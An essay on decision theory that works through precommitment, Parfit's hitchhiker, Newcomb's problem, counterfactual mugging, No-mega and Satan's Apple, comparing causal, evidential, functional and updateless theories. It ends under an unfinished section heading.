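# Unforeseen Situations and the Limits of Precommitment

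## Precommitment, policies and the situations left off the list

A precommitment is a step someone takes now that fixes what they will do later or makes the alternatives worse. Examples include signing a contract with a penalty clause and handing a friend the car keys before the first drink. When the step is irrevocable, philosophers often call it binding oneself. Precommitment is especially important in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose, because an agent can benefit from having committed to an act that it would not choose when the time came.

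The standard example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines his car breaking down at midnight in a desert where the only other driver is a stranger. He offers the stranger a large reward for a ride home, but he can pay only once they arrive. In this example, Parfit never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. Once home he would gain nothing by paying, so he would not pay. He knows this and cannot hide it, so the stranger leaves him in the desert for the night.

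Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide to pay, even though the decision would get him home, because a person who knows that he will not do something cannot decide to do it. He needs something that changes what he will later do. A trustworthy character or an enforceable contract would be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, assign numbers to the case. Their hitchhiker is dying, and death would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town and detects lies with 99% accuracy. If that accuracy holds for both honest and dishonest answers, a hitchhiker who will pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who promises to pay but would then refuse expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A commitment to pay is therefore worth up to $979,010 to the second hitchhiker. With these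 stakes, paying has the lower expected loss as long as the driver's accuracy is above roughly 50%.

### Newcomb's problem and four theories

Most of the theory developed around a more artificial puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take B alone. In later thought experiments, the honest and highly reliable predictor is usually called Omega.

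Gary Drescher's 2006 version of Newcomb's problem makes both boxes transparent. The predictor now fills B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the same problem as the hitchhiker's, with the million in place of the ride and the abandoned $1,000 in place of the fare.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates acts by their effects. An option's expected value depends on how likely each outcome is given that option, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that CDT takes this dependence to be causal, not merely evidential. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the opaque box being full, and nothing she does now can change p. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both. She usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor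 foresaw her choice.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that the agent would be most glad to learn she had performed. One-boxing is good evidence that box B is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing. The EDT agent therefore takes B alone. But if she sees the million first, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether it is there, so she takes both boxes, as the CDT agent does. For the same reason, neither agent pays the driver after reaching town.

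Yet both would have paid to bind themselves beforehand. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) explains why by contrasting a causal agent in Newcomb's problem with Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. The causal agent expects no such change, since she prefers an extra $1,000 both before and after the prediction. She would commit in order to influence the predictor, and she loses that motive once the prediction has been made.

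Two other theories do not require the commitment. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one gave a different answer to a sum, the other would too, and an accurate prediction is linked to the agent's choice in the same way. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent selects a whole policy, a function that gives an act for every observation she might make. She judges policies by her prior, the probabilities she had before taking those observations into account, and follows the best one even after learning which of the possible situations she is in.

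| Theory | What the agent evaluates | With which beliefs | Newcomb's problem | Two full boxes in view, or safe in town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Acts, by their causal effects | Current beliefs | Takes both | Takes both; keeps the fare |
| EDT | Acts, as evidence | Current beliefs | Takes B | Takes both; keeps the fare |
| FDT | Outputs of her decision procedure | A model that she does not condition on what she sees | Takes B | Takes B; pays |
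| UDT | Whole policies | The prior | Takes B | Takes B; pays |

Not everyone thinks the last column counts in favour of FDT and UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that it is rational to take both boxes when one can see that both are full, though he grants that most people who choose this way leave with $1,000 while nearly all one-boxers get the million. The two sides disagree about whether these payoffs settle which choice was rational, or whether one should judge an act only by what it can achieve in the agent's actual circumstances.

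### Choosing acts and choosing policies

In symbols the difference is small. Write x for the observation, a for an act, U for utility and E for expected value. An agent who selects acts by EDT picks

> the a that maximises E[U | x, a],

and a CDT agent picks the a that maximises E[U | x, do(a)], where do(a) is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for changing a and whatever a causes while leaving everything else alone. In both formulas the agent conditions on x. Now write π for a policy, so that π(x) is the act it gives for x. An agent who selects policies picks

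> the π that maximises E[U | π], and then does π(x).

The expectation here is under the prior, and x does not appear in it. The agent uses x only afterwards, to look up what to do.

If x is "I am in town", a hitchhiker who compares acts refuses to pay, because paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth $0. A hitchhiker who compares policies pays, because "pay if in town" is worth −$10,990 and "refuse if in town" is worth −$990,000. Arriving in town doesn't change the value of either policy. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a reference page from the online community where UDT developed, gives this as the reason an updateless agent survives.

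In Dai's first version, the algorithm chooses a single output rather than a whole policy. It receives a string of bits that encodes all its memories and sensory data, and picks the output with the best consequences across every program it cares about, including programs that the input rules out. In *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) writes this out as UDT1, in which an agent given input X chooses the output Y that maximises the sum, over possible histories E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E). Here M is the probability that the programs run as E describes if the algorithm answers X with Y. In Dai's revision, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a whole input-output mapping f before any input arrives, by maximising the sum of M(f, E) × U(E), and then returns f(X). "UDT" below means this policy-selecting version. The published equation for FDT sets one output for one observation, as UDT1 does,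 though Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to run it over policies.

An explicit precommitment names a situation and the act to perform there. Someone who makes several has in effect written a few lines of a table. The best policy is the whole table, with an entry for every observation in its domain. An agent following UDT does not have to write out this table, or a list of precommitments, in advance. She can work out the entry she needs when she reaches the situation, because the calculation gives the same answer then as it would have given earlier.

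A policy still needs a domain, and McAllister's formalism requires someone to specify the set of possible inputs at the outset. Dai's bit strings can encode anything the agent could perceive or remember, but this moves the difficulty to finding sensible probabilities for what follows from each answer. Dai leaves those probabilities to an unspecified "mathematical intuition".

### Four ways to escape a commitment

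An agent without such a policy has to rely on commitments she has actually made, and these take foresight. Hammond (2026) retells Homer's story of Odysseus in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. The sorceress Kirke warns Odysseus about the Sirens, then tells him he can stop his crew's ears with wax, and then that he can have himself tied to the mast. Earlier sailors had seen only a choice between a short route and a long detour. They found out what they had really been choosing when they heard the singing, too late to use the knowledge. Kirke's advice makes Odysseus aware of new possibilities, which philosophers call awareness growth. Hammond stresses that this differs from ordinary learning, in which evidence shifts probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind.

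A situation can stay off an agent's list of commitments for four different reasons, and the cases that follow test them in turn.

She may have thought of the situation and judged it too unlikely to justify a commitment. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Edward McClennen's example of a game in which using a commitment device could reduce a player's payoff from 3 to 2.8. For a traveller who puts the chance of meeting Parfit's driver at one in a million, the commitment that was worth $979,010 in the desert is worth 98 cents at home, less than a lawyer would charge to draw it up. An unmarried couple buying a house reason the same way when they admit that they might separate but skip the agreement about who would keep it. These are cases of ordinary uncertainty, because the people involved considered the possibility and gave it a low probability.

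The next reason is unawareness rather than uncertainty. The agent could have described the situation but never thought of it. For example, someone hands over the car keys before a party but doesn't think of the electric scooter in the hall. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), give the example of a person choosing a career who reasons flawlessly about pay, hours and prestige but overlooks health. On their definition, an agent is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further, so even absent-mindedness counts as a lack of awareness.

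Overlooking a possibility is different from giving it probability zero, and the economist Schipper has a test that distinguishes the two. An event is "null" for someone if what would happen in that event makes no difference to her choices. A person who is certain that her street will never flood treats "flood" as null, but not "no flood", since she would bet money on it. For a person unaware of flooding, both are null. Weighing probabilities more carefully can correct the first person if she is wrong, but it cannot do much for the second, because flooding is not among the possibilities she considers.

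Sometimes reflection would not have helped either, because the agent lacked the necessary concepts. Parents who set house rules about television and the telephone in 1985 could not have included one about social media feeds. Steele and Stefánsson's examples include the early industrialists, who had no idea of a global greenhouse effect, and the people who decided to build Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 without considering its low emissions, which may now look like its best feature. Scientists had already discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate, so the Icelandic example is less clear. Steele and Stefánsson concede that the line between a missing concept and a lapse of attention is blurry. They also argue that people can foresee that their awareness will grow without foreseeing what they will become aware of, which would still allow a general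 commitment to do, in any later situation, whatever one would have wanted to commit to.

Finally, an agent may think of a commitment too late. Suppose two colleagues each buy a lottery ticket, and it occurs to them to agree to share any winnings only after one of them has read the numbers in the paper. The pact would still have appealed to both after the draw if neither had looked, so the obstacle is what one of them has learned. The same problem arises in the counterfactual mugging, where Omega explains its offer only after a coin has landed. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent is too late once the predictor has made her prediction, even if the agent knows nothing about the contents of the box, because no commitment can then cause the million to be there. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) therefore note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that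 what a causal agent would have wanted to commit to depends on which earlier moment one asks about and on how the predictor makes her prediction.

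## Counterfactual mugging: an offer explained only after the coin has landed

The two colleagues with lottery tickets could have made their pact if they had thought of it a day earlier. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2009, describes a case in which nobody has the chance to make an agreement beforehand.

Omega appears to someone and tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100 and offers nothing in exchange. It explains that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given her $10,000, provided that she would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what someone would have done even when it never asks her, and everyone knows that it is honest.

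| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying looks like an excellent policy. After it, the person knows that the coin has fallen the wrong way and that she will not get the $10,000 whether or not she pays. The case is a "mugging" because someone demands money and gives nothing back, and "counterfactual" because paying benefits her only in a course of events that did not happen.

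Nesov adds two stipulations that close off easy reasons to pay. The deal is unique, so nobody can pay now in the hope of a better prediction next time, as they might if Omega kept coming back. The coin is also deterministic. Some physicists hold that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, and a reader who believes this might pay for the sake of a copy of herself who saw heads. Nesov therefore assumes that the coin lands tails in nearly all the branches. The 50% in the sum describes what the person knew before the toss, and no more than a sliver of reality contains anyone who collects the $10,000. (A later variant replaces the coin with a mathematical fact.)

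One reader of Nesov's post offered an everyday version. A prize company has two $100 tickets left, one of which must win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. He picks the loser and asks you for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him, and another reader said so at once. Others pointed out that paying Bob is easier than paying Omega because you have a long friendship with him and want him to do similar favours in future, neither of which applies to Omega. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from a friend who would not have repaid him, whereas Omega says explicitly that it would have.

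### With notice and without it

Suppose the person hears about the game a day ahead, before Omega has made any prediction. Nesov describes a contract she could sign with a third party, under which she loses $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and she does not pay. On tails she would then have to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so she would pay, and Omega would predict this.

Any of the agents introduced so far would sign the contract. A CDT agent sees that signing will cause Omega to predict that she will pay, so the contract is worth $4,950 to her, minus the third party's fee. An EDT agent values it the same, because signing is strong evidence that Omega will reward her on heads. Neither has to change her theory or care about events that did not happen, because the coin has not been tossed yet.

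In the actual case, Omega explains the game only after the coin has landed. The CDT agent could still phone the third party and ask for the same contract, but she no longer wants it because she knows the coin came up tails, so the contract would cost her $100 and bring her nothing. She had a reason to commit only before the flip, when she did not yet know about the game.

When choosing between the acts themselves, a CDT agent values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0. An EDT agent also values paying at −$100. Paying would be strong evidence that Omega would have given her the money on heads, but she is already certain that the coin didn't land heads, so she knows she won't receive it. She takes both boxes for the same reason when she can already see the million.

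An agent who selects policies compares the expected value of paying, $4,950, with that of refusing, $0, and so pays when Omega asks after tails. FDT gives the same answer when the agent applies it to whole policies, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a general reason to expect policy selection to do better than deciding after each observation wherever the two methods disagree. "After each observation, do what then looks best" is itself a policy, so an agent who selects policies can always imitate one who decides after observing, but not always the reverse. However, the advantage is in expected value under the prior, and someone who has just lost the toss may ask why she should still care about that.

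The label "policy selection" can also mislead, because it names only one of the two changes an agent must make to act as she would ideally have precommitted. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which represents an agent's rule for deciding separately from the decision it produces, she must choose the rule instead of the single act, and she must also stop conditioning on what she has observed. In Nesov's case, neither change is enough alone. An agent who chooses among policies but conditions on tails values "pay if asked" at −$100. One who ignores the coin's result but still counts only the causal effects of the act values paying at −$50, because she sees an even chance of losing $100 and no way for the act to influence a prediction that depended on her rule. She values paying at $4,950 only if she makes both changes.

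Oddly, an EDT agent expects to do worse if she learns how the coin landed before she decides. If Omega asked her for a binding answer before telling her the result, she would agree to pay on tails and expect $4,950. If Omega will tell her first, she expects nothing, so she would pay almost $4,950 not to be told. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about EDT in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B is full. Economists usually assume that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for receiving information.

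### The same structure in a card game

The same problem can be posed without Omega's strange powers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game between two ordinary players. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. The rules for Bob's own losses make honesty his best strategy. They play only once, and Bob cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

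If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob states p = 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high. She would then lose $1 with a high card, which makes her expected loss before the draw 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob can do no better than p = 0.5, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws.

Hiding the low card therefore costs Alice 25 cents, and the benefit is the 75 cents she would have saved if she had drawn a high card. Before the game, she would want to commit visibly to hiding a low card. Nesov's case has the same structure, with larger sums and a more reliable predictor than Bob. People do something similar when they keep an innocent secret so that their silence on other occasions will give nothing away, although they can usually expect those other occasions to arise.

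### The argument from foresight

Counterfactual mugging supports a more general argument for selecting policies, which runs as follows.

1. Before certain situations arise, an agent expects to do better if she is committed to an act that she would not choose once she was in them.
2. She can precommit explicitly to such an act only if she thinks of the situation in time, and it is worth doing only if the situation is likely enough to justify the cost.
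3. She will therefore meet some of these situations without a commitment.
4. An agent who selects policies by her prior performs the act anyway, because she can work out what the best policy requires when the situation arises.
5. So, judged by the prior, an agent who selects policies does better than one who chooses acts and relies on explicit precommitments.

This is a comparison of expected payoffs, and someone could accept all of it and still refuse to give Omega the $100. To conclude that she ought to pay, we need a further premise:

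6. If it would have been rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to perform it, even if one never made the commitment.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a very similar view in what they call the argument from precommitment. They argue that, for practical purposes, what matters is the action, and that an agent who predictably acts as she would have committed to act tends to get rich. Actually precommitting takes foresight and planning and can use up resources, so they call reliance on ad hoc precommitments "inelegant, expensive, and impractical".

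Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument from precommitment has force in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem because of the higher payoff. Nesov's case is harder for that argument. Someone who leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent problem gets the million that her policy earned, whereas someone who pays Omega on tails loses $100 and her policy has earned her nothing. Her policy did give her better prospects before the toss, but she can't point to her bank balance as evidence that she chose well.

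Suppose that each explicit commitment costs $1 to set up, and that being committed is worth $4,950 if Omega plays its game. If the chance of the game is q, the commitment's expected net value is $4,950q − $1, which is positive only when q is above 1 in 4,950. Most of the strange offers a person could imagine are far less likely than that, so she is right to leave them off her list.

Now suppose she can imagine 10,000 such offers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being made. Listing them all would cost $10,000 for an expected gain of $495, so she lists none, even though she has a nearly 10% chance of receiving at least one. An agent who selects policies gets the expected $495 without a list. Even if working out the right response costs her $1 of effort, she spends it only when someone asks her for money and she knows which offer she has received, so she expects to spend less than 10 cents.

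These figures are illustrative, and a larger prize would justify listing much rarer offers. They show that a careful, well-informed agent can still leave herself exposed, because each omission is sensible by itself. If one $1 commitment could cover all 10,000 offers, it would be a cheaper remedy, and even a CDT agent should buy it. The figures apply only to offers she has thought of, because she has no q to compare with 1 in 5,000 for an offer she has never considered.

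### "But nobody did commit"

The most natural objection is to the last premise. Why should it matter what someone would have committed to, if she never committed to it? Chris Leong pressed this question in December 2019 in a long exchange with the decision theorist Abram Demski. Leong leaned towards paying, but thought the usual justifications were too hasty.

Someone who refuses to pay on tails can agree that she would have wanted to commit before the toss, and that her refusal would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had come up heads. She thinks neither fact bears on what she should do now, so it is no use repeating them to her. Leong added that Newcomb's problem gives her no reason to reconsider. With a perfect predictor, someone who takes only box B finds that she was, in effect, committed to that choice all along, and she gets the million. But someone who refuses Omega on tails finds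 that she was never committed to paying, and she benefits from this by keeping her $100.

Demski answered that people do decision theory ahead of time, partly to settle how they will make decisions later. Someone thinking about the mugging today has not seen any coin land, so she expects a policy of paying to earn her $4,950 more than a policy of refusing. She should count that in favour of the paying policy. She should also count it against a theory if following it would mean committing to one act and then preferring another when the time comes. Once she has changed how she reasons, she has no reason to change back when Omega asks for the money, because she will judge the request by her new standards.

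Leong accepted this for future muggings, but he was interested in the one already in progress, where the person has considered nothing in advance. He also doubted that the clash between earlier and later preferences, which might persuade someone to part with $100, would persuade her to undergo torture. He asked Demski to imagine that Omega wants to cut off her hand, and would have saved her life if the coin had landed the other way. Demski replied with a more familiar case. Suppose that a friend would put himself in serious danger to rescue you, counting on you to do the same for him, and you turn out to be the one who must give up a hand. Demski argued that you have still had a good deal, because your life could just as well have been at stake.

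Each suspected the other of arguing in a circle. Leong pointed out that paying does better only on an average that includes heads, and they were disputing whether heads should still count. Demski responded that dismissing heads because the coin came up tails assumes that one should decide with updated beliefs, which they were also disputing. He added that nobody can describe the mugging without mentioning both results. If Omega demanded $100 with no story about heads, the person would face a different problem.

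One argument for paying gives no weight to events that did not happen. Omega might predict a person's choice by simulating her and telling the simulation that the coin came up tails. Demski noted that she then cannot be sure she is not the simulation. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and cares about the real person outside the simulation as much as about herself, paying is again worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The argument applies only if Omega predicts by simulation, which Nesov's description does not require, and it fails for a simulated person who cares only about herself.

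Demski's main reply works well for anyone who thinks about such offers before she meets one. But a person who decides in advance to reason as she would have committed to reason has all but made a general-purpose commitment. The reply is much weaker for someone who has never considered the matter, like the person in Nesov's story. Demski nearly conceded this. He said that refusing is reasonable in a pure one-off case, but so is any other behaviour, since the agent has not yet had a chance to learn. He doubted that real agents are ever in that position, because evolution or a designer has shaped them, and he saw no sharp line between that shaping and thinking ahead. He also warned that many details of his argument fail for agents with limited powers of reasoning. This had left him pessimistic about theories like UDT, though he would still pay.

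Leong's objection is about whether a person who does worse in the comparison of payoffs in the first five steps has acted irrationally, a question that also comes up in the puzzle known as Satan's Apple. None of this affects the comparison itself.

Within days, Leong and another forum member independently found a variant that Leong considered a much better argument for paying. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the person would also have paid after the opposite result. Someone who would pay on either result gains $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. Paying is therefore better in the actual outcome as well as on average, and anyone who refuses to consider the other result because it didn't happen forgoes $9,900.

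A critic replied that a selfish person could pay in this variant and still refuse Nesov's Omega. Her decision on heads is good evidence of how she would have decided on tails, so she can treat paying as her way of getting the $10,000, much as she might cooperate with an identical twin. Leong conceded that the variant does not show that anyone must pay in the original case, but he still thought it refutes the rule of considering only outcomes that fit what one already knows. His position seems about right, and it leaves the original mugging as the harder case, because there the person who pays on tails receives nothing.

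### No-mega

Someone might accept that she should do what she would have committed to do, but deny that she would have committed to paying. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* made the point with No-mega, a character as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega describes Omega's game to a person and, without giving her any choice to make, predicts what she would have done if she had met Omega instead and been asked for $100. No-mega gives her $10,000 if she would have refused and nothing if she would have paid.

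A policy can usually treat strangers differently, with one entry for Omega and another for everyone else. That doesn't work here, because No-mega rewards or ignores her based on what she would do if Omega asked for money. Her entry for Omega therefore affects what she receives in both encounters.

The reader imagined a box that releases No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. Before it opens, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p), because No-mega gives a payer nothing. The policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, because Omega gives a refuser nothing. Paying is the better policy when

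> 4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, that is, when p < 4,950/14,950 ≈ 0.33.

If the two are equally likely to appear, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000, so a UDT agent with that prior refuses to pay Omega.

An updateless agent is not supposed to revise the prior by which she judges policies, even when Omega is standing in front of her and the chance that she has met No-mega is practically zero. If she may take Omega's arrival into account, there is no clear reason why she may not take the tails into account as well. The result of the calculation depends on how much of what she has learned she includes in it. The table assumes that Omega and No-mega were equally likely at the start.

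| What she takes into account | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither Omega's arrival nor the coin | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| Omega's arrival, but not the coin | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Both | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

Nesov's sum belongs in the middle row. Defending it requires explaining why the calculation should include the news that Omega exists but not the news that the coin came up tails.

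The simplest defence is that whoever writes a thought experiment decides what is in it. Nesov's story contains no No-mega, so p is zero from the start and the agent does not need to learn it. Without some such rule, a critic could overturn any verdict by inventing another being, such as one who pays $50,000 to anyone willing to give Omega $100. This seems a fair way to read the puzzle, but it offers little guidance to a person who actually meets Omega, since nobody has fixed her prior. According to another participant in these discussions, Nesov admitted that he did not know what he would do in real life.

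A reply in the discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* takes p to be small before anyone appears, for an agent outside a thought experiment. Such an agent presumably has a broad prior, such as the universal prior, which gives more weight to possibilities with shorter descriptions. She pays because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. No-mega is less likely than Omega because any description of No-mega has to include a description of Omega's game and then add something. If the addition takes 100 bits, No-mega starts out less likely by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With p that small, the choice of row hardly matters, provided that the coin stays out of the calculation. But this argument relies heavily on one way of assigning probabilities, and a person who has never worked with such a prior may not recognise it as hers.

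Another defence is that for every No-mega there might be a Yes-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have paid Omega. If each has the same probability r, both policies gain $10,000r, and only Omega's own offer makes a difference between them. But there is no obvious reason for the probabilities to match exactly, and the person who proposed this defence was uneasy about it because a tiny imbalance could outweigh everything else if the stakes were high enough.

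No-mega weakens the foresight argument less than it weakens the verdict that one should pay. With p at 0.5, someone who could sign a contract in advance would commit to refusing, and an agent who selects policies refuses without a contract. That agent still does what she would have committed to do, and still avoids having to list situations in advance, but she now refuses instead of paying.

The objection does show how heavily the argument depends on the prior. *Embedded Agency* makes the related point that UDT is coherent only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An idealised agent can meet this condition because her prior already contains all the possibilities, but real agents have to think of new ones, and their earlier selves may not have known enough to decide what to do about them. A person who had never imagined Omega or No-mega had no value for p before the coin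 was tossed. If she now wants to act as she would have committed to act, she has to work out what probabilities she would have assigned, using what she has since learned about the kinds of offer that exist but ignoring how the coin came up.

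## Satan's Apple: whether losses from being unable to commit count against a theory

Someone who refuses to pay Omega after tails is $100 richer than if she had paid, so it is hard to convince her that she has made a mistake. In Satan's Apple, an agent who decides one act at a time is certain to end up much worse off than she could have been, because she cannot commit herself. Nobody predicts what she will do, and she knows the whole set-up from the start, so the cause cannot be a lack of foresight.

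The puzzle comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any of them, but if she takes infinitely many she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, from *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the first slice is half the apple, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Each slice's value to Eve equals its size as a fraction of the apple, and leaving the Garden has a value of −10. Satan offers the first slice after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has made every offer within two minutes. Eve believes her decision about one slice neither affects her other decisions nor gives any evidence about them.

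Suppose Satan offers her slice n, which is worth 1/2ⁿ. If she is going to accept infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave whether or not she takes this one. If she is going to accept only finitely many, she will stay whether or not she takes this one. Either way she gains 1/2ⁿ by taking it, so CDT and EDT both tell her to take it. The same reasoning applies to every slice, so she takes them all and ends up with

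> (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9.

If she had refused every slice she would have had 0, and if she had stopped after ten she would have had about 0.999.

This could not happen with a finite apple. If the apple had a million slices and Eve would be expelled from the Garden only if she took them all, she would refuse the last one because she could see the consequence. The infinite apple has no last slice, so no single slice determines whether she is expelled.

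If Eve had to choose her whole set of slices at once, she could pick a large finite number. No number would be best, since one more slice is always better, but Meacham lets standard decision theory permit any choice close enough to the upper limit of 1. The disaster occurs only when she has to decide slice by slice.

### How binding would save her, and who is at fault

Suppose Eve could irrevocably bind herself, at the first offer, to taking the first hundred slices and no more. This option is worth almost 1 to her, and both CDT and EDT would let her choose it. A mere resolution to stop would not help. If she resolved to stop after a million slices, she would still gain a little by taking the next one and, by her own reasoning, lose nothing.

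The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that even tiny independent chances of a lapse would ruin her. If she still had a one in ten million chance of accepting each later slice, then over infinitely many offers she would accept infinitely many slices with probability 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve cannot bind herself, and her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every slice. She loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself, which they do not count as irrational. They compare her to an infinite team of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one slice on her behalf. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he does best for Eve by recommending slice 37. The other advisors reason the same way, so Eve has to leave the Garden even though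 none of them has made a mistake.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the reply that each choice is rational but the sequence is not. People face individual decisions at particular times, they argue, so a rule about whole sequences could not motivate any of those decisions. They also note that an evidential advisor who thought the others reasoned as he did would have some reason to refuse, since his refusal would suggest that they were refusing too. As causal decision theorists, they do not accept this reasoning, and Meacham's version excludes it by making Eve's decisions independent. That assumption is strong, because she has exactly the same reason to take slice 38 as slice 37, and it would be natural for her to treat one decision as evidence about the other.

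The verdict also affects money-pump arguments, which philosophers often use to try to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational. A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that someone like Eve is vulnerable to a money pump although her preferences have no obvious defect. It concludes that money-pump arguments are invalid if binding and the other proposed solutions fail.

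### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalises the verdict on Eve into the Binding Principle, and Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed that this was their position. Under the principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Adam Elga pointed out that the principle needs a restriction. Without one, it would protect from objection an absurd theory on which agents should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they cannot.

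Even with the restriction, the Binding Principle excuses many losses. Meacham discusses an example of Arntzenius's in which someone bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees, who have a 90% chance of winning each game, and the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win or lose it. Whichever she is told, an EDT agent prefers the Red Sox bet, because it wins more or loses less. She therefore always backs the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, always backs the Yankees and expects to gain $7. An EDT agent who could bind herself before hearing the predictions would also back the Yankees, so under the principle her losses don't count against EDT. The principle would also excuse a theory whose followers refuse to pay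 Omega, since a follower who could have bound herself before the toss would have paid.

"Binding" here could mean having extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome that some course of action would have produced. It could also mean having the willpower to carry out any plan. Meacham argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean extra options, because willpower would not help an agent who follows standard decision theory. If she plans what the theory recommends at each step, she ends up where she would have ended up anyway. If she plans something else and carries it out, she is no longer following the theory.

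Meacham also distinguishes between kinds of strategy an agent might bind herself to. A comprehensive strategy gives an act for every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, her utilities and the acts available to her. It is much like a policy, except that it takes a whole decision problem as its input instead of an observation. A partial strategy covers only some decision problems and leaves her free in the rest, as an explicit precommitment does. If she can bind herself only to partial strategies that she has thought of, some unforeseen situations will still not be covered. If she can bind herself to any comprehensive strategy, she has an option that covers every situation.

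### Meacham's objection

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because an agent with extra options faces a different decision problem. Saying that Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself does not make the advice she received any better, because she could not bind herself in the situation she was in.

He supports this with a parallel from Death in Damascus, where a man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city she predicted he would choose. As soon as a CDT agent settles on one city, he thinks he would be safer in the other. Some defenders of CDT reply that the instability disappears if he can perform a "mixed act", such as choosing by the toss of a coin. Meacham answers that this changes the problem, because most people do not carry a suitable randomising device and because the reply assumes Death cannot predict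 the coin. With such a coin the man has a 50% chance of surviving, whereas in the original story he has almost none. Being able to randomise would be good, but so would being omniscient, and nobody thinks we should ignore a theory's bad advice to people who are not omniscient.

This parallel will not persuade everyone. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, thinks that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise, and is somewhat sympathetic to the view that they also need to be able to bind themselves. He adds that when the time comes, a bound agent carries out her plan like an automaton rather than making a decision. On this view, someone may rationally end up taking one box without ever rationally deciding to.

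Meacham accepts the weaker excuse that a bad result is no objection to any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This does not protect CDT or EDT, because he can describe a theory that avoids the result without binding.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do
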